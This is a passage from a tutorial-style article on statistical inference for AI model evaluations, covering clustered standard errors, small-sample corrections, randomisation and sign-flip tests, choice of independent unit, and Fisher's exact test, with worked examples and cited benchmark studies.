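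Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a standard tool in economics, for language-model evaluations with related questions. They don't require the analyst to know the correlation. Let *s*ᵢ꜀ be the score of trial *i* in group *c*, *s̄* the average of all the scores, and *n* the total number of trials. The clustered standard error of the average is

(1/*n*) × √( Σ꜀ ( Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ꜀ − *s̄*) )² ).

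Within each group, the analyst adds up the trials' deviations from the overall average and squares the total, then adds the squares across groups. The deviations partly cancel before the squaring if the trials in a group are independent, but they add up to a large total if the trials tend to succeed or fail together. When trials within a group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as a single observation. To compare two models on the same questions, the analyst applies the formula to the differences between their scores.

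The correction can be large. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP asks many questions about each passage of text, RACE-H is also a reading test, and MGSM is the multilingual mathematics test mentioned earlier. The last column shows how often a nominal 5% test of a model's score would give a false positive if it used the ordinary standard error and the clustered one were correct:

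| Benchmark | Ordinary | Clustered | Ratio | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 52% |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 7% |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 30% |

The method allows any pattern of dependence within a group. As MacKinnon and colleagues stress, the key assumption is that the groups are independent of each other, and the analyst has to choose the groups. If she treats each episode as a group when several episodes share an attacker, the standard error will still be too small.

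In the eight-episode data, the differences in successes are +2, +1, +1, +3, 0, +1, −1 and +2, and they average 1.125. Their squared deviations from that average sum to 10.875, so the clustered standard error is √10.875/32 = 0.103. The observed difference of 0.281 is 2.73 standard errors from zero, and the bell curve gives a p-value of 0.006, smaller than the pooled test's 0.024. Part of the drop is legitimate because this calculation uses the pairing, but eight groups are too few for the formula.

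### Too few independent units

The formula measures each group's deviation from an average that includes the group itself, which makes the squares slightly too small. With *G* equally large groups, the estimated variance is too low by a factor of (*G* − 1)/*G* on average. The estimate is also noisy, because it rests on only *G* squared totals. Sometimes it is far too low, and the bell curve makes no allowance for this. If the group totals themselves follow a bell curve, a nominal 5% test has the following false positive rates:

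| Independent groups | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 8 | 11% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 50 | 6% |

When the groups are the same size, the analyst can fix both faults by multiplying the variance by *G*/(*G* − 1) and replacing the bell curve with Student's *t* distribution with *G* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails. For the eight episodes, this raises the p-value from 0.006 to 0.038. It is the same as running a paired *t*-test on eight differences, one per episode. The result is exact only if those differences follow a bell curve, which differences between counts out of four can't quite do. The sign-flip test doesn't need that assumption.

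Economists have developed several corrections for groups of different sizes. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the most reliable of the three common versions is usually the one that recalculates the estimate leaving out each group in turn, although it can be too cautious. A few very large groups are especially problematic. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) applied a diagnostic test to 31 articles from two leading economics journals that used conventional clustered errors, and found potentially misleading results in about 77% of them.

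Evaluators can easily overlook how few independent groups they have. Suppose a red-team benchmark contains 200 episodes, written as 25 variations on each of eight scenarios. If the average results of episodes from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and an analyst who treats all 200 episodes as independent has a false positive rate of 29%. Clustering by scenario but still using the normal distribution lowers the rate to about 11%. Adding the *t* correction brings it close to 5%, but a result then has to be 2.36 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, so the analyst will miss more real effects.

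Writing more variations barely helps. The 200 episodes give about as much information as 59 independent ones, and 2,000 episodes from the same eight families would give only as much as 77.

### Small evaluations without any clustering

Small samples make confidence intervals unreliable even when every question is independent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) studied this through simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem). They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. They then calculated confidence intervals from each data set and measured their *coverage*, the share of intervals that contained the true rate, which should be 95% for 95% intervals.

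With 100 questions, the usual interval based on the central limit theorem had 92.5% coverage. A test that rejects any value outside the interval would therefore have a false positive rate of 7.5%. A direct calculation for the same set-up gives coverage of about 77% with ten questions and 50% with three.

Most of the shortfall comes from models that get everything right or everything wrong, because the formula then gives a variance of zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. When true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every possible score is equally likely, so this happens in 2 of 11 data sets with ten questions and in 2 of 4 with three. In real evaluations, it would happen rarely with a mediocre model but often with a strong defence.

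For a single success rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing the standard interval with either a *Wilson interval* or a *Bayesian interval*. The Wilson interval contains every success rate that a bell-curve test wouldn't reject when the test uses the variance implied by that rate instead of one estimated from the data. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, here one in which all success rates are equally plausible, and updates it with the results. After *S* successes in *N* trials, this gives a Beta(*S* + 1, *N* − *S* + 1) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%. For a model that solves 20 tasks out of 20, the standard interval runs from 100% to 100%, while both alternatives run from about 84% to 100%.

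The simulations also covered questions in groups whose success rates differed. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave adequate coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates the variation between groups, gave adequate coverage at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it for such data.

That comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian method, because the simulated data came from the same distributions that the method assumed, which guarantees the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with other distributions of success rates, and the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the standard ones. But the clustered formula they tested had none of the small-sample corrections that economists use. The results are good evidence against applying Miller's formula unchanged when there are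 only a few groups, but weaker evidence that Bayesian methods are necessary.

For two models answering the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues again found that the non-Bayesian intervals had poor coverage in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian interval that takes the pairing into account. Their appendix shows that the standard paired interval had very similar coverage to the Bayesian one when the two models were equally good, and that a difference appeared only as the models' true success rates moved apart. One likely reason is that when both models get exactly the same questions right, the standard interval shrinks to exactly zero, which is correct only if the models are equally good. So the standard paired interval seems less reliable for estimating the size of an improvement than for testing whether there is one.

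### Noise between runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured how much single-run scores vary, using 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The attempts came from ten runs of each of 12 configurations, which combined three models, two *scaffolds* (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two settings of *temperature* (which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word). The standard deviation of the score from run to run was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points.

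Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory make a model deterministic, didn't remove the variation. In one example, two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) of the model's reasoning. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run later put its code in the wrong place and failed, while the second solved the task.

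The study recommends choosing the number of runs based on the size of the improvement an evaluator wants to detect. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, she needs about nine runs per agent to detect a two-point improvement 80% of the time, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement equally often.

But every run used the same 500 tasks, so these figures leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The study's results allow a rough estimate of its size. The model Devstral-2 with one of the scaffolds solved 63.5% of tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. If each run had drawn 500 new tasks, the standard deviation would have been about 2.2 points. The ratio of the two variances implies that about a quarter of the variance comes from chance within a task and three quarters from differences between tasks. The within-task correlation is therefore about 0.74,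 near the top of the range Mustahsan and colleagues found on GAIA.

Ten runs of this agent on the same 500 tasks give 5,000 trials, and counting them all as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 points. For a claim about similar tasks in general, the standard error is about 1.9 points, and extra runs on the same tasks could not bring it below about 1.8.

### How many sources an evaluation needs

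Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested what happens when an evaluator draws a fixed number of problems from fewer and fewer sources. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated by changing details such as the numbers in a template. A small mathematics model answered 100 problems each time, drawn from between 10 and 100 templates:

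| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The intervals that treated the problems as independent stayed about 13.5 points wide, while the true spread more than tripled. With ten templates, they missed the correct score about half the time. The last column comes from a *cluster bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples whole templates to see how much the score changes. Its intervals included the correct score more often, but still not often enough with ten templates, for much the same reason as clustered standard errors.

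The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories, the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks were as informative as about 26 random ones. The cluster bootstrap's coverage was only 53% with two repositories. With one, it was zero, because resampling a single repository always gives the same score.

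Qiu's solution is to estimate the correlation from other data, such as a pilot study or the published results of earlier agents, and multiply the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% in the concentrated designs on both benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the results of three earlier agents were nearly as useful as those of ten. On the mathematics benchmark, predictions were dependable only when the pilot had at least 15 original questions.

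The method worked less well for estimating the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage fell as low as 76%. A correlation estimated for one model may be wrong for another, because the correlation varied widely among the SWE-bench agents.

A large design effect can also come from sampling only some kinds of question. Qiu grouped the problems of another mathematics benchmark, MATH-500, by subject and difficulty, and drew samples from only some of the groups. Treating the problems as independent gave coverage of just 58%. When every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, coverage rose to 99%. The evaluator could fix that problem by choosing a balanced set of questions, without finding new sources.

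## How does a randomisation test turn episodes into one p-value?

The small-sample corrections still compare an estimate and its standard error with a theoretical curve. A *randomisation test* replaces the curve with a list of results calculated from the data. The analyst reassigns the arm labels in every way that chance could have assigned them, recalculates the result each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed result. The permutation test for streaks worked the same way, except that the analyst shuffled the order of the shots.

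### The procedure

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the usual version is the *sign-flip test*:

1. Choose the independent unit, such as the episode.
2. Reduce each unit to a single number, the difference between the two arms.
3. Choose a statistic that combines these numbers, such as their sum.
4. Reverse the signs of the differences in every possible combination, and recalculate the statistic for each. With *M* units there are 2^*M* combinations, including the original one.
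5. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of combinations whose statistic is at least as far from zero as the original.

Reversing a unit's sign is the same as swapping its A and B labels. If the choice of agent makes no difference, a unit that came out at +2 was equally likely to come out at −2.

Step 2 must combine all of a unit's repeated measurements into its one number. In *Detecting Silent Action-Interface Mismatch with Calibrated Relational World Models*, Zhu, Li and Tang (2026) compared methods for spotting faulty robot commands on 432 recorded episodes. They divided the episodes into training and test sets 100 times per task, so each episode was in the test set at least 12 times. They averaged each episode's test results before any inference, because dividing the same recordings again doesn't add new ones. They then used a bootstrap, but a sign-flip test would need the same averaging.

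### The eight episodes again

In the eight-episode data, the differences between agents A and B are +2, +1, +1, +3, 0, +1, −1 and +2, which sum to 9. Reversing the sign of the zero changes nothing, so the other seven differences give 2⁷ = 128 distinct sign patterns. The largest possible sum is 11, when all seven are positive. Making any one of the four differences of size 1 negative lowers the sum to 9, so one pattern gives 11 and four give 9. Another five patterns give −11 or −9. The two-sided p-value is therefore 10/128, or 0.078.

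The full reference list looks like this:

| Sum after flipping | ±11 | ±9 | ±7 | ±5 | ±3 | ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sign patterns | 2 | 8 | 16 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| p-value for such a result | 0.016 | 0.078 | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.688 | 1 |

The paired *t*-test gave a p-value of 0.038 on the same differences. Comparing its *t*-statistic with a bell curve gave 0.011. An evaluator using the 5% threshold would report a significant improvement from either of those tests but not from the sign-flip test.

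The disagreement comes entirely from the reference distribution. Write *S* for the sum of the differences and *Q* for the sum of their squares. The *t*-statistic is

*t* = *S* √(*M* − 1) / √(*MQ* − *S*²),

which is 2.55 here, with *M* = 8, *S* = 9 and *Q* = 21. Flipping signs never changes *Q*, so a sum further from zero always gives a *t* further from zero. A sign-flip test based on *t* would rank the 128 patterns in the same order and give the same 0.078. The *t*-test instead compares 2.55 with a smooth curve, but the real reference list is lumpy. Only 1.6% of it lies beyond ±9, but another 6.25% lies exactly at ±9, and the *t*-test's p-value falls between the totals with and without that lump.

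A different statistic can give a different p-value. A *sign test* counts only which agent won each episode. Agent A won six of the seven episodes that had a winner, and 16 of the 128 patterns are at least that lopsided, so the p-value is 0.125. This test ignores that A's largest win was by three successes and its only loss was by one. A one-sided test based on the sum gives 5/128, or 0.039. That test would be legitimate if the evaluator had decided beforehand that only an advantage for A mattered. Trying all of these tests and reporting the smallest p-value would raise the false positive rate, so she has to choose the unit, the statistic and the direction before she looks at the results.

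### Why the false positive rate is controlled

The proof holds the sizes of the differences fixed and lets only their signs vary. If the null hypothesis is true, all the sign patterns are equally likely, so the observed statistic is a random pick from the reference list. The test rejects if at most 5% of the list is at least as extreme as the observed statistic.

An entry leads to a rejection only if at most 5% of the list is at least as extreme as it is. This is true of the least extreme rejecting entry, and all the other rejecting entries are at least as extreme as that one, so together they make up at most 5% of the list. A random pick therefore has at most a 5% chance of being a rejecting entry. This holds whatever the sizes of the differences, so it holds overall.

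Halkiewicz and Kałuża (2025) use ranks to make the same argument in *Finite-Sample Inference for the Difference-in-Differences Estimator via Dual-Margin Permutation*. Under the null hypothesis, the observed statistic is equally likely to take any place in the list.

The proof holds for any number of episodes, any number of trials in each and any shape of curve, even if the statistic is a poor one. The evaluator with ten paired runs per episode, whose sum of squared standardized differences came out too large, could keep that statistic and build a reference list for it. Every entry would be computed with the same division by estimated variances, so the inflation would affect both the observed value and the reference values.

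She would have to flip the signs of individual runs, though. Flipping the sign of a whole episode's mean difference leaves its square unchanged, so every entry in the list would be identical and the p-value would be 1. Flipping individual runs is valid only if the runs in an episode are independent of each other.

### What has to be true

The proof assumes that all sign patterns are equally likely. This requires the arms to be *exchangeable* within each unit, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of any result. Equivalently, reversing the sign of any difference must leave the joint distribution of the differences unchanged. Independent differences that are each symmetric about zero satisfy this.

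An evaluator can make the assumption true by design. Suppose a human red-teamer attacks a defended and an undefended model in the same session. If the undefended model always comes first, practice or fatigue will affect the two arms differently, and the test may reject even if the defence does nothing. If the evaluator tosses a coin in each session to decide the order, both labelings are equally likely. The guarantee then follows from the coin toss and the sharp null hypothesis that no unit's outcome depends on its arm.

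Without a coin toss, she needs an argument that the differences are symmetric about zero. They are if the two agents have the same success rate on every task and each gets the same number of independent trials. They can also be symmetric when the agents differ on individual tasks, as in the earlier example where A was better on half of all tasks and B was better by the same amount on the other half. On a random sample of such tasks, a difference of +3 is as likely as −3, so a sign-flip test that flips one sign per task rejects at most 5% of the time.

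Crashed runs can break the symmetry. Suppose both agents succeed 90% of the time, but A has four completed trials on a task and B has only one. A has the higher success rate about 10% of the time, when B fails its single trial and A succeeds at least once. B has the higher rate about 31% of the time, when it succeeds and A fails at least once. The average difference is still zero, but B has the higher rate about three times as often as A. Randomly discarding surplus trials until both agents have the same number restores the symmetry if the crashes were unrelated to whether a trial would have succeeded.

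Running one arm in March and the other in May is harder to correct. Any change to the model's servers or tools between those dates affects only one arm, and reassigning labels cannot separate its effect from the effect of the arm.

### When the arms ran on different tasks

Sign-flipping requires paired results. If each agent attempted a different set of tasks, the analyst instead shuffles the agent labels among whole tasks. Medical researchers do the same in *cluster randomised trials*, which assign entire hospitals or villages to a treatment. *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* (Blette, Kahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The analyst calculates the statistic, repeatedly shuffles the treatment labels among the clusters and recalculates it, then finds the share of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the original. Everyone in a cluster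 gets the same label in each shuffle, just as all the trials of a task would.

Suppose the eight-episode scores had come from 16 separate tasks, eight chosen at random for each agent. Agent A's scores would be 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 3, and agent B's would be 2, 2, 2, 0, 2, 1, 2 and 1. There are 12,870 ways to choose which eight of the 16 tasks get the label A. In 238 of them the A tasks have at least 21 successes, as they did here, and in another 238 they have at most 12, a gap at least as large in B's favor. The p-value is 476/12,870, or 0.037.

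The earlier calculation for separate tasks gave about 0.10, but it used an assumed correlation of 0.3 between trials of the same task. These scores happen to vary less from task to task than scores from independent trials usually would.

The unpaired p-value is smaller than the paired one of 0.078, even though pairing usually helps by cancelling differences in task difficulty. In this data set, the two agents' scores are almost unrelated across tasks, so there is little to cancel. The paired test also has a much coarser reference list. The evaluator still can't switch to the unpaired test, because both agents attempted the same tasks. Chance could have swapped their labels within a task, but it could not have moved a score from one task to another.

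### The smallest p-value a design can give

A reference list with 128 entries can't give a p-value below 1/128. For a two-sided test the minimum is 2/128, because reversing every sign gives an equally extreme result. With *k* nonzero differences, the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2^*k*. For unpaired arms with *n* units each, it is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose *n* units out of 2*n*.

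| Nonzero pairs, or units per arm | Smallest p-value, paired | Smallest p-value, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |

A paired design therefore needs at least six units that differ to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, for the same reason that five coin tosses were too few. With ten comparisons and a threshold of 0.005 for each, it needs at least nine. The *t*-test has no such limit. If all eight differences had been +1, their estimated variance would be zero and the *t*-statistic infinite, whereas the sign-flip p-value would be 2/256, or 0.008.

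Units in which the arms tie don't count toward the minimum. This can leave a large evaluation with few usable units, especially when attacks rarely succeed in either arm. If only five of 200 episodes differ between the arms, the p-value can't be lower than 0.063.

A small comparison with a human in *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can turn application code into a running, monitored system. A junior engineer directing the model Claude-Sonnet-5 attempted 25 of the benchmark's tasks and completed 23, while the model working alone completed 18. They had the same outcome on 18 tasks, and the engineer won six of the other seven. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.125, as it did for agents A and B. If the engineer had won all seven, the p-value would still have been 0.016.

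The statistic can also tie with other entries in the reference list. The analyst has to count these ties as at least as extreme. In the eight-episode data, counting only sums beyond ±9 would lower the p-value from 0.078 to 0.016. A test that counted this way would reject at both ±9 and ±11, sums that chance alone produces 7.8% of the time. Rounding errors in software can cause the same mistake by making equal decimals differ slightly, so it is safer to compare whole-number counts where possible.

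Because the possible p-values come in steps, the test is often stricter than its nominal level. With the difference sizes in the eight-episode data, only a result of ±11 leads to rejection at the 5% level, so the false positive rate is 1.6%. This strictness reduces false positives but also makes real improvements harder to detect.

### Drawing reassignments at random

A computer can quickly check all the sign patterns for 20 units, since there are about a million. For 50 units there are about 10¹⁵, so the analyst uses a *Monte Carlo* version of the test, which draws a random sample of the patterns.

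The natural estimate of the p-value is *b*/*B*, where *B* is the number of random patterns and *b* is how many of them give a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. It has a flaw. If none of the random patterns happens to be that extreme, the estimate is zero, although the observed pattern is itself on the full list and the true p-value must be greater than zero. Halkiewicz and Kałuża use the standard correction, which they credit to a 2010 paper by Phipson and Smyth:

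*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *B*).

The correction counts the observed result as one of the draws. Under the null hypothesis, the observed pattern and the *B* random ones are *B* + 1 draws from the same list, and the observed one is no more likely than any other to be the most extreme. The rank argument applies to these *B* + 1 values, so the false positive rate stays at or below 5% even with a small *B*. More draws make the p-value depend less on which patterns happen to be drawn, and usually increase the test's power.

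Without the correction, a nominal 5% test can have a false positive rate of 5.9% with 100 shuffles, 5.2% with 500 and 5.02% with 5,000. Blette and colleagues use the uncorrected share, but they recommend 5,000 shuffles for a real analysis, where the difference is negligible. The correction matters more when an evaluator runs many comparisons, because an uncorrected p-value can be zero, which passes any threshold, however strict.

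The estimate also varies from one set of draws to the next, with a standard deviation of about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*B*). For a true p-value of 0.05, this is about 0.01 with 500 draws and 0.003 with 5,000, so two analysts with the same data could land on opposite sides of the 5% line. Fixing the random seed in advance prevents anyone from redrawing until the result looks better. Going through the whole list of patterns, where feasible, removes this variation. The Monte Carlo procedure that Ding and colleagues specify for FDE-Bench takes 20,000 random draws from a list of only 16,384 patterns. They later went through all 16,384 and reported the exact p-values.

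### The unit decides the answer

A randomisation test protects against false positives only if the evaluator flips whole independent units. Suppose she adds a reworded copy of each of the eight tasks, and both agents score the same on each copy as on the original. She now has 16 differences, 14 of them nonzero. If she flips all of them separately, 82 of the 16,384 patterns are at least as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value drops from 0.078 to 0.005 even though the copies add no information.

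Suppose the original tasks came from four scenarios, with two tasks each, in the order of the table. The scenario differences are 3, 4, 1 and 1. All four favor agent A, but four units can't give a p-value below 0.125.

| What the analyst flips as one unit | Units | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Every task and every copy separately | 16 | 0.005 |
| Each task with its copy | 8 | 0.078 |
| Each scenario with all its tasks | 4 | 0.125 |

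The right row depends on how the evaluator made the tasks and what the tasks have in common, not on the scores, which are the same in every row.

FDE-Bench has 136 tasks in 14 families, such as writing container files from source code or repairing broken alerts. Tasks in a family share much of their structure, so Ding and colleagues flip the signs of whole families. Let *dᵢ* be 1 if only the first model solved task *i*, −1 if only the second did, and 0 otherwise. Their statistic is

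*T* = (1/*n*) Σ_f *σ*_f Σ_{i in f} *dᵢ*,

where *n* is the number of tasks and *σ*_f is the sign given to family *f*, which is +1 for every family in the real data. Each of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to choose the signs gives one entry in the reference list.

Gemini-3.6-Flash solved 75.0% of the tasks, and the cheaper Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite solved 52.9%. Only 24 of the 16,384 assignments gave a gap at least that large, so the p-value is 0.0015, which is strong evidence that the models differ on this kind of work. Claude-Sonnet-5 solved 72.8%, and 9,728 assignments gave a gap at least as large as the one between it and Gemini-3.6-Flash. That p-value is 0.59, so the order of the top two could easily be chance.

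These p-values depend on treating the 14 families as independent. The benchmark also groups the families into four broader areas: containers, orchestration, monitoring, and tasks that combine all three. If results within an area shared a cause, there would be only four independent units, and no comparison could reach a p-value below 0.125. Ding and colleagues' choice of the family as the unit seems reasonable, since their argument is about task structure shared within families, but the exact calculation doesn't test whether the families are independent.

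The statistic also weights every task equally, so the largest family (18 tasks) has six times the influence of the smallest (3 tasks). Averaging within each family first would give an equally valid test of a claim about the average family.

The number of units flipped in a randomisation test is sometimes much smaller than the number of decisions. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studied agents that move files while background events lock and unlock them. An agent issues several commands per episode, and a mistake in one may affect the next, so the paper's paired comparisons flip the signs of whole episodes. One experiment tested whether an agent changed its action after an event had made its earlier notes wrong. Reasoning before each action raised this measure by 0.26 for Qwen3-8B and 0.21 for Qwen3.5-9B, on a scale from −1 to 1, with p-values below 0.001. The 150 decision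 points per model came from 144 and 148 episodes respectively, so the choice of unit hardly mattered. In another experiment, 400 saved prompts for Qwen3.5-9B came from only 90 episodes, and flipping each prompt separately would have greatly overstated the evidence.

The right unit can also change with the claim, even for one set of results. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies a game in which one agent can pay to reveal a hazard that threatens the other. One experiment optimized the agents' prompts automatically. For the model Muse Spark 1.1, the share of games in which both agents made the right final choice rose from 22.2% to an average of 100% over three separately optimized prompts.

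If the claim is about these three prompts, each game can be a unit, and more games give more evidence. If the claim is that the optimization method generally works on this model, each prompt is a unit. With three units, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, however many games we run per prompt.

All three of Claude Opus 4.8's optimized prompts also reached 100%, but one made the agents pay for information every time, while the other two had the agents guess the hazard from a pattern. When Malenfant removed the pattern, the first prompt stayed at 100% and the other two fell to 12.5%. Playing more games with those three prompts could not show how likely a fourth optimization would be to exploit the pattern.

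Random seeds can create the same problem across models. Malenfant evaluated most of the open-weight models on three matched seeds. Suppose an intervention improves ten such models by the same amount on each of three shared seeds. Flipping the 30 results independently gives a p-value of about two in a billion. But if an easy seed can make the intervention look better for all ten models at once, the analyst has to flip all the results for a seed together. That leaves only eight patterns, and the p-value is 0.25.

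### How the tests perform in simulations

The proof guarantees the false positive rate if the assumptions hold, so simulations are most useful for showing how badly the alternatives do and how much power the test loses in exchange for the guarantee. Halkiewicz and Kałuża studied a *difference-in-differences* estimate, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. An evaluator could use it to check whether an update helped one model more than another. They simulated 5,000 data sets at each of ten sample sizes, from 20 to 400 observations. The observations were all independent, so correlation within groups could not cause false positives.

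Their main proposal is a "doubly randomised" test, which randomly reassigns both the treatment labels and the before-and-after labels. With 20 observations, a nominal level of 5% and a true effect of either zero or two standard deviations, four of the tests performed as follows:

| Test | False positive rate | Share of real effects detected |
|---|---|---|
| *t*-test, basic robust standard error | 11.4% | 62.8% |
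| *t*-test, usual cluster-robust standard error | 8.2% | 55.4% |
| *t*-test, leaving out one observation at a time | 3.1% | 37.8% |
| Doubly randomised test | 4.3% | 18.5% |

The first two tests detect more effects partly because they reject too easily. Their false positive rates came close to 5% only at around 100 observations. Heavy-tailed, skewed or unequal errors made little difference. Halkiewicz and Kałuża attribute the inflation to *leverage*, the strong influence that single observations have on the estimate when each of the four combinations of group and period has only about five observations.

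The doubly randomised test kept its false-positive rate within the chosen level at every sample size, but with 20 observations it missed more than four fifths of the large effects. The leave-one-out *t*-test found twice as many and controlled false positives just as well in these simulations. Shuffling only the treatment labels, while keeping the number of treated observations fixed, also controlled false positives and was always more powerful than shuffling both sets of labels. The doubly randomised test is probably weaker partly because it draws each label independently, which sometimes leaves only one or two observations in a combination. Averages of so few observations are very noisy, so they put many extreme values in the reference list.

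Their proof of exactness also doesn't fully apply to these simulations. It requires that shuffling the labels leave the probabilities unchanged, but the simulated outcomes differ by group and by period even when the treatment has no effect, so shuffling mixes observations that aren't exchangeable. That seems to have made the test slightly too cautious here, but the 4.3% is a result from these simulations and isn't guaranteed in the way the eight-episode calculation is.

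The study by Blette and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison because it uses the same statistic with two reference distributions. They tested whether a treatment's average effect is the same when every patient counts equally as when every hospital (cluster) does. This is the medical form of the choice between trial-weighted and episode-weighted averages. Their statistic weights each cluster by how far its size is from the average. They compared it both with a *t* distribution and with the values obtained by shuffling the treatment labels among the clusters.

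In simulations with 30 to 100 clusters, both versions kept their false positive rate near 5% when the analysis included no other variables. Their results differed when the analysis adjusted for characteristics of the clusters, which can increase power but requires estimating more coefficients from the same few clusters. The adjusted *t*-test needed about 70 clusters to reach an acceptable false positive rate, while the adjusted randomisation test was accurate at every number of clusters tried. A regression model with a term for the interaction between treatment and cluster size had a false positive rate of about 10% with 30 clusters when the form of that term was wrong.

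They also applied both versions to a real trial of a sedation protocol in 31 children's intensive care units, which enrolled between 12 and 269 patients each. Without adjustment, the *t*-test gave a p-value of 0.67 and the randomisation test gave 0.70. After adjustment for cluster size and the patients' risk of death, the *t*-test gave 0.064 and the randomisation test gave 0.150. With only 31 clusters, the 0.064 is weak grounds for calling the result a near miss, because it comes from the version that over-rejected in the simulations. In a simulated example with 100 clusters, the adjusted p-values were nearly the same, at 0.0027 and 0.0032.

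## Which exact tests use the outcomes inside each episode?

The sign-flip test reduced each episode to one difference and gave a p-value of 0.078 on the eight-episode data. If the trials within an episode are independent, their separate outcomes hold more information than that difference. Several exact tests use this extra information, and all of them build on a test for a single episode.

### A single episode

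In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported results on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network. A new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

*Fisher's exact test* measures how often chance alone would divide the successes this unevenly. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the models are equally good at this attack and the attempts are independent, any nine of the 20 were equally likely to be the successful ones. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. There are C(20, 9) = 167,960 ways to choose the nine, and C(10, 6) × C(10, 3) = 25,200 of them give six to Mythos Preview and three to GPT-5.5. In general, if arm A has *n*₁ trials,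 arm B has *n*₀ and *t* trials succeed in total, the probability that exactly *a* of the successes fall to A is

C(*n*₁, *a*) × C(*n*₀, *t* − *a*) / C(*n*₁ + *n*₀, *t*).

The probabilities of these splits follow the *hypergeometric distribution*. Adding the more lopsided splits (7–2, 8–1 and 9–0) brings the count to 31,060, or 18.5% of all the ways. Including the equally lopsided splits that favor GPT-5.5 doubles that share, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37.

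Ten attempts per model are too few to establish much. Mythos Preview would have needed 9 successes for its difference from a rival with 3 to be significant at the 5% level. Even if the true success rates were 60% and 30%, Fisher's test would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 50 attempts per model, and the result would still apply to only one simulated network.

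The test goes back to an experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which *A Survey of Exact Inference for Contingency Tables* (Agresti, 1992) uses as an example. A woman claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. Fisher gave her eight cups, four of each kind, and told her to pick out the four with tea first. Only one of the 70 possible choices is correct, so a perfect score has a one-sided p-value of 0.014. Getting three of the four right gives a p-value of 0.243.

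When the arms have different numbers of trials, the two tails are not symmetric, and statisticians use several rules to decide which opposite results are equally extreme. For 10 successes in 100 against 20 in 100, Agresti reports that the three most popular rules all give a p-value of 0.073. For 10 in 101 against 20 in 100, doubling the smaller tail gives 0.069, but the other two rules give 0.050. An evaluator should therefore choose the rule before seeing the data.

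Fisher's test is often much stricter than its nominal level. With nine successes in 20 attempts, a 7–2 split gives a p-value of 0.07 and an 8–1 split gives 0.005. No split gives a value in between, so a test at the 5% level has a false positive rate of only 0.5% at that total. Critics object that the test treats the total number of successes as fixed when nobody fixed it in advance. If A succeeds three times out of three and B never does, Fisher's p-value is 0.10, while a test by George Barnard that leaves the total free gives 0.031. Fisher replied that the possibility of less informative totals, which didn't occur, doesn't make the actual result more convincing. Barnard later disavowed his own test.

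### How fixing the total removes the baseline

Suppose every trial in an episode succeeds with probability *p*, whichever arm it belongs to. The probability of *a* successes in arm A and *t* − *a* in arm B is then

C(*n*₁, *a*) × C(*n*₀, *t* − *a*) × *p*^*t* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*₁ + *n*₀ − *t*).

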